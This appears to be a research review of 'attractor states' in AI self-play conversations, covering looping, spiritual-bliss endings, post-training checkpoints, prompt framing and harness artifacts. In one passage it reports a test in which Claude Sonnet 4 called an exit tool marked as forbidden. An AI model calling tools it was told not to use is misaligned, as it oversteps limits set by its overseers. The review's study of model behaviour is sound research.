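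The figure of 70% also sounds more dramatic than it is. Suppose that each message has a fixed chance h of starting a loop, and that no run ever escapes from one. The chance of a loop within n messages is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With 50 messages, an h of only 2.4% is enough to produce loops in 70% of runs. A tendency that would be hard to notice in single texts can therefore dominate long exchanges.

The set-up differs from chatbot self-play in ways that could change the result in either direction. Each model received only the other's last fragment, often cut off mid-sentence. In ordinary self-play, a model receives the whole conversation, which may include twenty earlier copies of the same line. The full history might make it more likely to copy the line again, or it might let an assistant comment on the loop, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

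Researchers knew about this kind of repetition long before anyone called it an "attractor". *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) recounts that earlier work treated loops and bland text as failures in how software samples a model's words. One remedy was *nucleus sampling*, which discards the least probable words and draws from the rest. Maiti and colleagues used nucleus sampling, keeping the words that made up 95% of the probability, and still got loops in most runs. They used only one temperature, 0.7, so it isn't clear how many of the loops would remain at other temperatures.

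### Following one model through post-training

Comparing stages of post-training avoids the problem of format, since every version can use the same chat template. Few developers publish intermediate *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for OLMo. The MATS researchers ran their standard self-play experiment on several of these.

OLMo's post-training has three stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to imitate example answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then shows it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one. Finally, *reinforcement learning* has the model write its own answers and rewards the successful ones. The conversations changed considerably along the way:

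| Checkpoint | Content of the self-play runs |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 1,000 | Bullet points about being a safe and helpful assistant, with growing chains of postscripts |
| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | Polite offers of help, repeated word for word in every run |
| DPO | Programming tutorials, a fantasy story with an advancing plot, ideas for a festival |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Physics, gene editing, the light organs of the vampire squid |
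| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | "Zen" in four of five runs: leaf emojis and lines such as "(Just being. Together.)" |

Taken at face value, the table suggests that post-training can create, remove and replace an end state within one model's history. After supervised training, the two instances only offered each other help. After preference training, they had something to talk about. Late in reinforcement learning, something resembling the quiet end of the spiritual bliss state appeared, even though Anthropic had no part in making the model.

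Each checkpoint had only five runs, one from each of five similar opening prompts, which is too few to support much of this. Four zen runs out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 40% to over 95%. Even if an earlier checkpoint had no zen runs out of five, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.05 under Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts. The researchers also looked at many checkpoints, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. In what appears to be their tally for the released model, only two runs out of five were zen. Chance could easily explain the drop from four to two (p = 0.52), so it doesn't show that the tendency faded, but it is another reason not to rely much on the four.

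The evidence for a difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is stronger. If all five runs looped before DPO and none did afterwards, the p-value would be 0.008. The researchers describe nearly this pattern, but they don't give an exact count of loops for DPO.

Single runs at other checkpoints drifted into breathing exercises or minimalist poetry, so late reinforcement learning may have made the zen ending more common rather than creating it. The study also covers two versions of OLMo with 32 billion parameters. One answers directly, and the other first writes out its reasoning, which was removed from the transcripts. A change between two checkpoints can be attributed to further training only if both belong to the same version.

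*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measures looping across training stages with a much larger sample of 9,183 generated texts per checkpoint and a margin of error of at most one percentage point. Averaged over the models, 13.8% of texts looped after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after FTPO, a further training step aimed at removing loops. Reinforcement learning didn't bring the loops back, and the final models looped in 0.2–1.1% of texts.

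As in the OLMo runs, looping was common after supervised training and rare after a later stage. The comparison is loose because *Jais 3* tested single answers and because FTPO, unlike ordinary preference training, targets loops directly. The rates still suggest how much a small change could matter in a conversation. If each message in a 30-message exchange had a 13.8% chance of starting a loop, and no exchange escaped a loop once it began, 99% of runs would end up looping. With a 1.2% chance, 30% would. Temperature also has a large effect. After supervised training, the 7-billion-parameter Jais model looped in 18.8% of texts at temperature 0.1 and in 7.7% at 0.6, so checkpoints are comparable only at the same temperature.

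Preference training doesn't always make a model more varied. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models in repeated cycles to see whether a trait would grow. Traits often grew with DPO but rarely with supervised fine-tuning. In a small Qwen assistant, repeated DPO amplified a bliss trait until the sentences were short and repetitive, though still roughly grammatical. With supervised fine-tuning, a model trained to talk about luck ended up writing mostly repeated emojis. The paper selected these cases as illustrations, and they come from cycles of training rather than from conversation. Still, they show that post-training can bring an assistant to something like the end of a bliss conversation without a conversation partner. Whether DPO has this effect presumably depends on which answers are marked as preferred in the training data.

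### Do converging models fall back to base-model behaviour?

The MATS researchers ran the OLMo experiment partly to examine the "base model mode" hypothesis, which holds that the influence of post-training weakens during a long exchange between chatbots.

Some of the evidence fits a pretraining origin. Maiti and colleagues found that base models loop when connected to each other. The OLMo checkpoints with the worst loops came from the earliest stage of post-training, which is closest to the base model. Grok's strings of invented compounds also look more like the output of a malfunctioning text predictor than an assistant's.

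The content of the loops fits a pretraining explanation less well. The OLMo instances repeated typical assistant phrases, such as "As an AI, I don't have personal desires", and thanked each other for offers of help. A base model could have picked up some of these phrases from chatbot text on the web, but that would not by itself explain why they recurred from every opening. At the supervised stage, the loops seem to reflect a narrow version of the models' assistant training rather than a departure from it.

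The timing of the zen endings also casts doubt on the hypothesis. They were most common after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, when the model had received far more post-training than at the checkpoints that discussed physics and squid. If the endings were base-model behaviour that persisted through post-training, more post-training should generally have made them rarer. Five runs per checkpoint are too few to refute the hypothesis, however. The published results also begin at supervised fine-tuning, so they don't include the base model, whose behaviour the hypothesis is about.

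A more modest version of the hypothesis is easier to defend. Pretraining could supply the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text already contains, and post-training could supply the patterns that assistants start with. Ko and Geiping discuss a related argument by the writer nostalgebraist, who holds that post-training never fully defines the assistant's character and that the model fills the gaps with material from both stages of training. On this view, how a conversation ends may depend on a combination of the two stages that neither would produce alone.

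Because OLMo's weights are published, an experimenter could run a sharper test by feeding a finished self-play conversation to both the assistant and its base model and comparing the probabilities each assigns to every next word. If the assistant falls back to base-model behaviour, the two sets of probabilities should grow more alike as the conversation goes on. The comparison would have to stop before the conversation becomes repetitive, since any competent model can predict the next word of a line that has just appeared twenty times. The experimenter could also run the same measurement on an equally long conversation that stays on an everyday subject. If the probabilities grow more alike there too, the cause is length and has little to do with the end state.

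### Claude models under one protocol

Outsiders don't have access to Claude's base models or checkpoints, so the available evidence comes from comparing finished releases. The most systematic comparison is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and recorded each conversation's main topic and end state. The shared setup removes the differences in prompts and length that make most comparisons between studies hard to interpret.

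| Model | Most common main topic | End state with a reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Emoji exchanges, about 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emojis, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emojis, 57% |
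| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about ending, 55% |

The two figures marked "about" are bar-chart readings from *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of these results. The rest come from Anthropic's text. The spiritual bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. A fall from 64 runs in 200 to none is far too large to be due to chance.

Emoji use changed just as sharply. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emojis per conversation, Mythos Preview averaged 37, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2. Opus 4.5 therefore used only about 40 emojis across its 200 conversations, so very few of them can have ended in an exchange of emojis. Yet more than half of the conversations with its successor, Opus 4.6, ended that way. This change must come from post-training if Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 share a base model, but it could come from either stage if they don't.

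The same ambiguity affects the whole table. The table is good evidence that the endings depend on the model, but successive releases are not controlled experiments, as Bowman noted of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview's circular endings reflect a habit that also appears outside self-play. Anthropic reports that the model tends to wind down conversations with people, or attempt a last word, earlier than they expect, even on subjects it seems engaged with. When one user pointed this out, the model broke off its reply mid-sentence and then confirmed that it had done so on purpose. Two instances that share this habit but can't end the conversation would probably spend a long time discussing how to end it. This explains the content of the circular endings fairly well without invoking a base model, but it doesn't show which part of training produced the habit.

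### Why Claude Opus 4 has two different figures

The figure of about 35% for Claude Opus 4 is far below Anthropic's earlier finding that 90–100% of the model's self-play conversations turned to consciousness. Most of the difference probably comes from what Anthropic counted.

The 2025 figure counts every conversation that touched on consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of the models' own existence. The 2026 figure assigns each conversation a single main topic. A run with eight messages about consciousness, twelve of mutual thanks and ten of cosmic poetry would count towards the 2025 figure but not the 2026 one, unless the person or model sorting the runs treated the thanks and poetry as part of the same topic. Consciousness could have come up in every run and still have been the main topic in only a third of them.

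The 2026 categories are also narrower. They separate consciousness from introspection and from uncertainty, including a model's uncertainty about its own experience. Consciousness was the main topic in under 5% of Mythos Preview's conversations, compared with 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's, but *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* puts introspection at about 30% of Mythos Preview's conversations, in addition to the 50% on uncertainty. Mythos Preview typically opened by asking its partner for an unrehearsed answer about what its experience was like. Under the broader 2025 description, most of these conversations would probably have counted as about the models' own existence. The models became more doubtful when discussing the subject, but they may have discussed it nearly as often.

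The end states have a similar problem, because Anthropic's description of spiritual bliss changed. In 2026 it described the state as long sequences of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. The 2025 description also included calm gratitude, Sanskrit and silence. Exchanges of blank space and exchanges of emojis now each have their own category. Anthropic's representative transcript from 2025 moves from "Namaste" to notes of silence, so it might not count as spiritual bliss under the newer scheme. The 32% for Opus 4.1 therefore doesn't show that the state was less common in that model than in Opus 4, where "most" runs had reached it by turn 30. The state's disappearance in later models is harder to explain as relabelling, because the emojis changed too. The older models favoured sparkles, stars and infinity signs, while Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly used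 waves, thumbs-up signs and plain smiles.

Differences in the prompts may account for some of the remaining gap. Anthropic could measure how much by reclassifying the 2025 transcripts with the 2026 categories. If about 35% of them were then classified as mainly about consciousness, the prompts would have made little difference.

The system cards for the more recent models Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no section on open-ended self-play, so they don't extend the comparison. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such results for Claude Fable 5.2 either. Three of these cards, for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do have sections on consulting earlier snapshots or checkpoints of the model about its situation. Anthropic could therefore run a much better test than a comparison of finished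 releases. Running 200 self-play conversations on each of several snapshots from one model's post-training would hold the base model fixed and show when a given ending appears.

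## Does the end state survive a change of opening prompt and framing?

Anthropic compared its model releases using many phrasings of a single invitation to act freely, so the endings it found could depend on that invitation as well as on the models. An experimenter can test this by starting some runs with other openings and by telling the speakers different things about their situation.

### What an open invitation contains

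Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a typical open-ended prompt in their main dialogues. It names no task, and several of its phrases could push a conversation towards spiritual language:

| Wording | Possible effect | Alternative to compare |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI agent engaged in dialogue with another AI agent" | Makes being an AI an obvious first topic | Leave the partner undescribed |
| "complete freedom to explore any topic" | Leaves nothing to work on or finish | Set a practical task |
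| "direction that calls to you" | Borrows the language of inner calling | Use plain wording |
| "Engage authentically and thoughtfully" | Asks for an earnest, reflective tone | Leave the tone open |

Their surveys suggest that this prompt has an effect before any conversation begins. They asked the models to rate 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Average ratings on all four scales were higher after this prompt than after the single sentence "You are an AI agent", and higher still after a full dialogue.

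A shared prompt can also make different models sound alike. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, GPT, Claude and Gemini models received a prompt to keep attending to their own processing. None had a conversation partner, but their descriptions of that state were more alike than their descriptions under any control prompt. So when models from several developers reach the same end state under the same suggestive prompt, dialogue isn't necessarily the cause.

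A plain assistant prompt isn't neutral either, because it casts both models as assistants and gives neither a user to help. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang used only "Hello there" and an instruction to be a helpful assistant. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 4 instance conceded that it must be the human user, then asked for advice on working from home and described its trouble with household chores. Other runs settled into polite statements that neither side had anything to add. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly discussed consciousness under Anthropic's open invitation, so framing seems to matter a great deal for this model. Zhang describes no spiritual endings, but gives no count of runs, and some runs included extra tools and instructions.

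Framing one speaker may be enough to affect both. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* ran GPT-4o in self-play with the MATS researchers' set-up and got orderly plans for consulting stakeholders in education. The comments also include an exchange between GPT-4o and a persona called Fi. GPT-4o had no persona and wasn't given Fi's description, yet it wrote about breath, sanctuary and silence as Fi did. These are single transcripts, but they give good reason to separately vary what each speaker is told.

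### Drawing openings from a pool

Since no single prompt is neutral, the best remedy is to use many and let chance choose among them. A reasonable procedure is:

1. List categories of opening before running anything, such as practical requests, sums, small talk, news, fiction, encyclopaedia text and philosophical questions.
2. Fill each category with existing text, so that the experimenter doesn't write openings that suit a theory.
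3. Publish the pool, the share of each category and the random seed for the draw.
4. Draw an opening for each run, and give every model the same draws.
5. Report the end states for each category as well as overall.

Maiti and colleagues came close to the second step by drawing their 50 opening sentences equally from five kinds of source. The MATS researchers used five near-identical prompts, which protects against a quirk of one phrasing but not against an effect of offering the model freedom.

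The make-up of the pool affects the results, so researchers need to publish it in advance. *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes an attempt to group the states that a set of existing conversations produced in DeepSeek V3. About 20% of those conversations were close to pornographic, and one of the resulting groups was "sensual / embodied". A different pool might not have produced that group. The model also mattered, since the same procedure produced no such group with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

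The framing needs to be randomized separately from the opening prompt. If one study tells two AIs that they are free and another gives two assistants a spreadsheet problem, a difference in their endings could come from the framing or the opening. Three yes-or-no choices (whether the prompt says that the partner is an AI, whether it offers freedom, and whether it uses reflective language) make eight framings. With 240 runs, each framing gets 30, but each choice can still be tested by comparing 120 runs with the other 120. Randomizing the opening and framing separately also shows whether, for example, a practical opening prevents the spiritual ending only when the speakers don't know that they are both AIs.

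The topic should also always appear in the same place, because "Talk about climbing" is a stronger instruction in a system prompt than in a first message. In the standard harness, a system prompt stays at the top of both speakers' records, while an opening message goes to one speaker and ends up further back as the conversation grows.

### What distant openings can establish

If conversations that begin with a sum, a recipe and a question about death all end in the same way, the opening can't be what decides the ending. The theory of *iterated learning* makes this argument precise. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners. The first hears some sentences, guesses which language they came from and produces new sentences in that language. The next learner hears only those new sentences, and so on. Each learner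 weighs what it hears against its *prior*, the probability it gave each language before hearing anything:

P(language | sentences) is proportional to P(sentences | language) × P(language)

Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a language at random according to these probabilities, the chance of a late learner speaking a given language approaches the prior for that language, whatever the first learner heard. This happens because the prior affects every learner's choice, while only the first learner hears the opening sentences.

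Their formulas for two languages carry over to a simplified conversation in which each message is either ordinary or spiritual and depends only on the message before it. Let a be the chance that a spiritual message follows an ordinary one, and c the chance that an ordinary message follows a spiritual one. Then

long-run share of spiritual messages = a ÷ (a + c)

difference that the opening still makes after n messages = (1 − a − c)ⁿ

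| a | c | Long-run share | Chance that message 30 is spiritual, after an ordinary opening | The same, after a spiritual opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0 | Set by the opening | 0 | 1 |

The conversations in the top two rows have the same end state in the long run, but after 30 messages only the faster one is nearly independent of its opening. So if different openings lead to different endings, the runs may have been too short. The bottom row is an extreme case of what Griffiths and Kalish call a "sink", a state that a chain enters and never leaves. If there are several sinks, the opening can permanently affect where the chain ends up. A word-for-word loop and an endless farewell both look like sinks, so a model could have more than one attractor state and reach different ones from different openings.

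Human chains show both patterns. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned how one quantity depended on another from the previous person's answers. In 28 of 32 chains, the answers settled on a rising straight line within a few people, even when the first person had seen a curve or random points. Three other chains settled on a falling line, and two of those had started with one.

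As with amplification, convergence from many openings doesn't measure the strength of the underlying tendency. Suppose each learner has a prior of 60% for language A and 40% for language B, and hears one sentence from the previous learner. Half of all sentences fit both languages equally well, and when the languages differ, speakers produce a misleading sentence 5% of the time. If learners choose a language at random, weighted by their updated probabilities, 60% of late learners speak A. If they always choose the more probable language, the language changes from A to B only after a misleading sentence, with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. It changes from B to A after any ambiguous or misleading sentence, with probability 0.525. The long-run share of A is then 0.525 ÷ 0.55, or 95%.

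The same mild preference therefore produces a modest majority or near-uniformity, depending on how the learners choose. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports a similar effect in people. Artificial languages lost all their unpredictable variation as they passed from person to person, although each learner had only a weak bias against it. Lowering a language model's temperature makes it more likely to pick the most probable word, so runs at different temperatures may converge to different degrees even if the model's preferences are the same.

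In self-play, unlike in these chains, each speaker sees the whole conversation, including the opening, so the opening's influence is not guaranteed to fade. This makes it more impressive if very different openings lead to similar endings. Language models are also not ideal Bayesian learners, a limitation that *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges. The paper uses these chains to estimate what models expect before seeing any data.

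The most important difference from an opening message is that the system prompt stays in context for every message. Like the prior, it affects each step of the conversation, whereas the effect of an opening message can fade. If runs from a hundred varied openings all reached the spiritual bliss state under a prompt about two free AI agents, that would show that the process leads to the state regardless of the opening. But the process consists of the model, its partner, the framing and a harness that forces every reply. To attribute the state to the model, the experimenter still has to vary the other parts.

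### Comparing runs as statisticians compare chains

Statisticians have a closely related problem when they use long random sequences, also called chains, to explore a complicated probability distribution. A chain can look perfectly stable because it is stuck in one region. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains from a diverse set of starting points. They compare the chains with a statistic called R-hat:

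R-hat = √(V ÷ W)

W is the average variance within a chain, and V estimates the total variance, including differences between the chains' averages. A value close to 1 suggests that the chains agree.

To apply this to self-play, an experimenter could score each of the last ten messages for spiritual content. Suppose that four runs average 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, each with a variance of 0.01. Each run looks settled when viewed alone, but R-hat is about 4.7 because the runs have settled around two different scores. Vehtari and colleagues also split each chain in half, which would reveal a conversation that is still drifting.

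How much the comparison tests depends on how widely the starting points vary, so five phrasings of one invitation would test very little. R-hat can also mislead when runs end in word-for-word loops, because there is almost no variance within a loop and a trivial difference in wording between two runs can produce an enormous value. The score should therefore measure a theme or style relevant to the question, and the experimenter should report each run's average score alongside R-hat.

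### Seven models under one framing

Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of the spiritual bliss state. Each of seven models had five self-play conversations of 60 messages. Every conversation used the system prompt described above and opened with "Hello!". The models ran on their providers' default settings with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each conversation into one of six phases, from ordinary task-oriented talk to compressed symbols and silence. The last two counted as spiritual bliss.

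| Model | Usual result | Late messages in a published example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Spiritual bliss | Notes of gratitude and "peaceful silence" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Spiritual bliss | "[Presence.]", sent back and forth |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Spiritual bliss | "We met." |
| Qwen3 235B | Spiritual bliss | "Forever in the quiet." |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Earlier phases | Instructions for laying out a myth as a PDF |
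| Grok 4.3 | Earlier phases | New filings in an imaginary lawsuit about a flood |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Earlier phases | – |

The summary by model omits some variation. Of the 30 runs by the six models other than Haiku, 21 reached the bliss phases. The four models that usually reached them had only 20 runs in total, so at least one run by GPT-4.1 nano or Grok 4.3 must have reached them too.

These runs don't support the claim that the end state reflects dialogue itself. Lopez-Sola and colleagues base that claim partly on models reaching the same region "from different starting points", but every main run used the same greeting and system prompt, so the starting points weren't far apart.

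Their measurements also show that the model affects how conversations end. They reduced the messages to a few main dimensions, and bliss runs differed from the others mostly along the second. Differences between models accounted for 43% of the variation on that dimension over whole conversations, and 72% from turn 20 onwards. This agrees with Ko and Geiping's finding that conversations still ended in model-specific regions after neutral roles replaced opposing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models of the same generation from one developer, also ended differently under identical prompts.

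So the result supports the narrower claim that several models from different developers tend to reach spiritual language when a prompt tells them they are free AI agents talking to one another. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that the state is not general.

They did try a change of framing, replacing "AI agent" with "philosopher" to see whether the model's assigned identity was driving the path of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano had six such runs each, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B had one each. They published only average paths for this variant, with no count of spiritual endings. The change is also a poor test of whether the invitation matters, because a philosopher with complete freedom has at least as much reason to discuss existence as an AI agent, and the rest of the prompt, with its talk of authenticity and inner direction, stayed the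 same.

### Sums, tax and encyclopaedia prose

The study's most informative comparison involves only DeepSeek V4 Flash. Lopez-Sola and colleagues opened three runs with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!" and kept the AI-agent system prompt unchanged. They also ran one dialogue between tax accountants and one between accountants who help clients evade tax.

| Identity in the system prompt | Opening | Runs | Reached spiritual bliss |
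|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | "Hello!" | 5 | 5 |
| AI agent | Arithmetic problem | 3 | 0 |
| Tax accountant | "Hello!" | 1 | 0 |
| Tax accountant who helps evasion | "Hello!" | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows used the same model, system prompt and harness, and differed only in the opening message. By Fisher's exact test, a split as extreme as five out of five against none out of three would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For so few runs, this is fairly good evidence that neither dialogue nor the suggestive prompt was enough to bring this model to the bliss state within 60 messages. It is also the study's clearest evidence against attributing the state to dialogue itself.

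The arithmetic runs might eventually have reached the end state too. Lopez-Sola and colleagues call them a "maths drill", and a drill can always supply another problem. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes a parallel in iterated learning, where chains of learners ended with degenerate languages if they had no need to communicate, but kept learnable and expressive ones if they did. A task may likewise keep a conversation useful for as long as the task lasts. Running the drill for several hundred messages, or giving the speakers only three problems, would test this. The tax dialogues suggest that identity matters as well, but this is only a suspicion because they are single runs.

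To find out why DeepSeek V4 Flash gave safer answers to harmful requests after a dialogue, Lopez-Sola and colleagues replaced the dialogue with 59 turns of Wikipedia text, formatted as if two speakers had written it. They then asked the model 50 harmful questions about biology. This control tests whether a long stretch of any text changes later safety answers. It can't test convergence, because the model wrote none of the 59 turns. An experimenter could adapt it to do so by letting two instances continue from the end of the text. The text is very far from gratitude and silence, so if the instances drifted there, it would be hard to attribute the drift to the opening.

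### The source of the six phases

The phase scheme limits what the study could find. Lopez-Sola and colleagues condensed it from work that Recursive Labs, a small online research project, posted to GitHub in 2025. In a forum post, *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, Recursive Labs reports analyzing 1,500 conversations across three model architectures and claims that the state appears reliably despite changes in starting context, instructions and model size. If the data supported this claim, it would largely answer the question about openings and framing.

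The post gives the titles of a table and several figures but no data, so readers can't tell which openings Recursive Labs tried or how often each one led to the bliss state. Much of the argument rests on an analogy with Langton's ant, a simple simulation in which a moving point recolours squares on a grid and eventually builds a regular path. Recursive Labs sees the same principle in that path and in Claude's use of the spiral emoji. It cites Anthropic's maximum of 2,725 uses, which came from a single extreme transcript.

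The DeepSeek runs that opened with arithmetic are evidence against the claim, repeated in IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, that the state shows "remarkable resistance to redirection".

The scheme itself has gaps. In the condensed version, reflection on the conversation makes up less than 5% of the content in phase 1, 25–40% in phase 2 and 60–75% in phase 3, so a conversation at 15% or 50% fits none of them. More seriously, every phase is a step towards bliss, so a conversation that settles somewhere else can only be classed as being at an early phase. The judge put the published Grok 4.3 run in phase 1, "initialization", although by the end its two instances were stuck on successive stages of one lawsuit and began their messages with the same words. That run may have reached an attractor state that the scheme doesn't cover.

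Lopez-Sola and colleagues also told the judge, before it classified a conversation, that conversations between AIs tend to follow this pattern. But to avoid mistaking a long farewell for symbolic silence, they accepted the final phase only if the conversation had stayed in phase 4 or later for at least four consecutive windows before the closing repetition. The published excerpts from the four bliss models also look much like Anthropic's original description, so the broad result probably doesn't depend on the scheme, though the exact count of 21 runs might. A second judge with an "other" category and no description of the expected pattern could check the count.

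### Set topics and forbidden habits

Bowman doubts that a set topic keeps Claude out of the state. In his account, the speakers move on to gratitude and then bliss once they have finished with a subject. In the *Asterisk* interview with him and Fish, he calls bliss the default outcome for Claude Opus 4 in particular, but adds that prompts that steer towards something else do prevent it.

These remarks fit the DeepSeek results if the end state depends on whether the subject runs out. A chat about a film reaches a natural end within a few messages, but a maths drill doesn't have to. Bowman gives no counts and doesn't name the subjects, so his account is an expert's impression of many transcripts, not a measurement. An experimenter could test this explanation by choosing subjects that take roughly 5, 20 or 50 messages to exhaust and recording when gratitude first appears. If gratitude consistently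 follows the end of the subject, the opening mainly affects how long the conversation takes to get there. If some subjects never lead to gratitude even after they run out, the opening also affects where the conversation ends up.

The MATS researchers tried something similar with GPT-5.2, which usually builds frameworks and templates in self-play. They asked it to talk about climbing. The two instances began by asking each other about styles and skill levels, then drafted a script for explaining to strangers why gyms grade their routes differently. They ended by exchanging the same two short lines, including "Grades are local." The conversation stayed on climbing, but the instances still refined a text until there was nothing left to refine.

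They then tried to suppress the habit directly. A new system prompt asked for a natural conversation and listed nine prohibitions against frameworks, numbered versions, decision trees, code and similar things. The opening prompt offered complete freedom. The instances started with a thoughtful exchange about why busy days can feel empty. By turn 22 they had built a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task, and they ended with a set of rules for writing one rough paragraph.

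Three runs with both the prohibitions and the climbing topic gave roughly similar results. The conversations stayed on climbing but became very detailed diagnoses of how one slipping foot leads to the next failure. A climber who saw them told a reader of the post that the speakers seemed to have read a lot about climbing without ever doing it.

In these runs, the opening prompt largely determined what GPT-5.2 talked about, but its step-by-step, procedural manner persisted under a different topic and even under explicit instructions to avoid much of it. A tendency that returns despite attempts to remove it is better evidence of an attractor state than one that appears when nothing discourages it. The evidence is still thin, since the post shows only one conversation in which the prohibitions were given without a topic.

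The prohibitions may also have led the model back to planning, because a list of nine kinds of planning keeps planning in the context for the whole conversation. Giving the same list to Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely builds frameworks, would test this. If it also began designing procedures by turn 22, the prompt would be the more likely cause, and if it didn't, the case for a habit specific to GPT-5.2 would be much stronger.

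The MATS researchers also changed the social setting. They built a harness from the prompts of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and had several Claude agents write in a forum thread. After about 20 turns, the agents were discussing consciousness and describing their own thread as proof of a collective mind. Claude's usual theme therefore appeared in a public forum with more than two speakers as well as in private conversation. But the framing still presented the agents as AIs among other AIs, which is the part most likely to suggest that theme.

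## Which artifacts of the harness can look like a tendency of the model?

Two runs with the same models, opening and framing can end differently if the harness, the software between the speakers, differs. In the usual setup, the harness makes each instance answer every message, labels the other instance as a human user and produces the record that researchers read. Any of these can create an *artifact*, an effect of the method that looks like a tendency of the model.

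### Having to reply

When Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 4 instances to end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. They discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, as in the ordinary runs, but typically brought the conversation to a natural close without spiritual exploration, emoji exchanges or meditative silence.

So the talk of consciousness and the gratitude don't depend on preventing the speakers from leaving, whereas the spiritual phase seldom appeared unless the harness kept the conversation going. This doesn't show that the exit option steered the speakers away from that phase, because a conversation that ends at turn 7 gives no evidence of what would have happened at turn 25. If every turn had the same one-in-seven chance of being the last, only about 1% of conversations would reach turn 30, so almost any state that appears late would be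 missing from the sample.

An experimenter could learn more by deleting the stop signal from finished conversations and making the instances continue. If they reached bliss as often as in ordinary runs, the option to stop only cut the conversations short. If they reached it less often, knowing about the exit or having said goodbye probably changed the direction of the conversations.

On present evidence, Claude Opus 4 reaches the spiritual bliss state when it can't end the conversation, but usually doesn't when it can choose when to stop. The state also depends on the model, since other models ended differently when the MATS researchers kept them talking.

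The model's willingness to talk also varies with what the user wants, so seven turns isn't a fixed limit. In Anthropic's test with simulated users, Claude Opus 4 was least likely to leave before turn 7 when the user wanted code, legal advice or an explanation of a concept. Those users gave it something to do, unlike a copy of itself with complete freedom.

An exit option can also change a conversation even if no model uses it. In some runs in *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang gave Claude models exit tools with alarming descriptions. One was marked as forbidden, and others would supposedly burn $10,000 or kill puppies. Claude Sonnet 4 called the forbidden tool once, and no model called the harmful ones. Yet Zhang's impression was that the models became more guarded and fell into repetitive endings sooner when the tools were present. Zhang did not count the runs, and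 some also had a system prompt demanding that the models end the conversation. An ordinary exit tool is much less strange, but it still introduces the idea of stopping. A fair comparison group would have a harmless tool unrelated to stopping, such as one that saves a private note.

Forced replies may also explain the silence at the end of bliss conversations, because a model with nothing to add still has to produce something. In Zhang's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to say goodbye for dozens of messages, which shrank to single words, thumbs-up emojis and finally "[No response]". Claude Opus 4.6 ended up sending invisible characters. Neither conversation was spiritual. Claude Opus 4's "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]" could be the same behaviour, which looks like meditation because the conversation before it was more mystical.

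Requiring a reply every turn would account for the calm ending that simple amplification doesn't predict. To test this, a harness could let each speaker pass without adding anything to either record. If the bracketed silences disappeared but the mystical language remained, the silences were probably substitutes for stopping.

Letting a model choose when to stop doesn't make the length of a conversation realistic. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, showed models 735 real conversations, each eight turns long, and asked after every turn whether the user would leave. GPT-5.4 identified the correct turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. An exit option therefore replaces the experimenter's arbitrary limit with the model's stopping habits, which are worth studying but differ from a person's.

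If a speaker signals that it wants to stop by writing "I'm ending the conversation now" in an ordinary message, its partner will answer, and the farewell loop begins. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, avoids this by storing the decision to stop separately from the messages the partner sees.

### Two assistants and no user

When both speakers have a plain assistant prompt, neither has a user to help. This probably explains why the OLMo instances thanked each other for offers of help and the GPT-5.2 instances asked each other for personal details.

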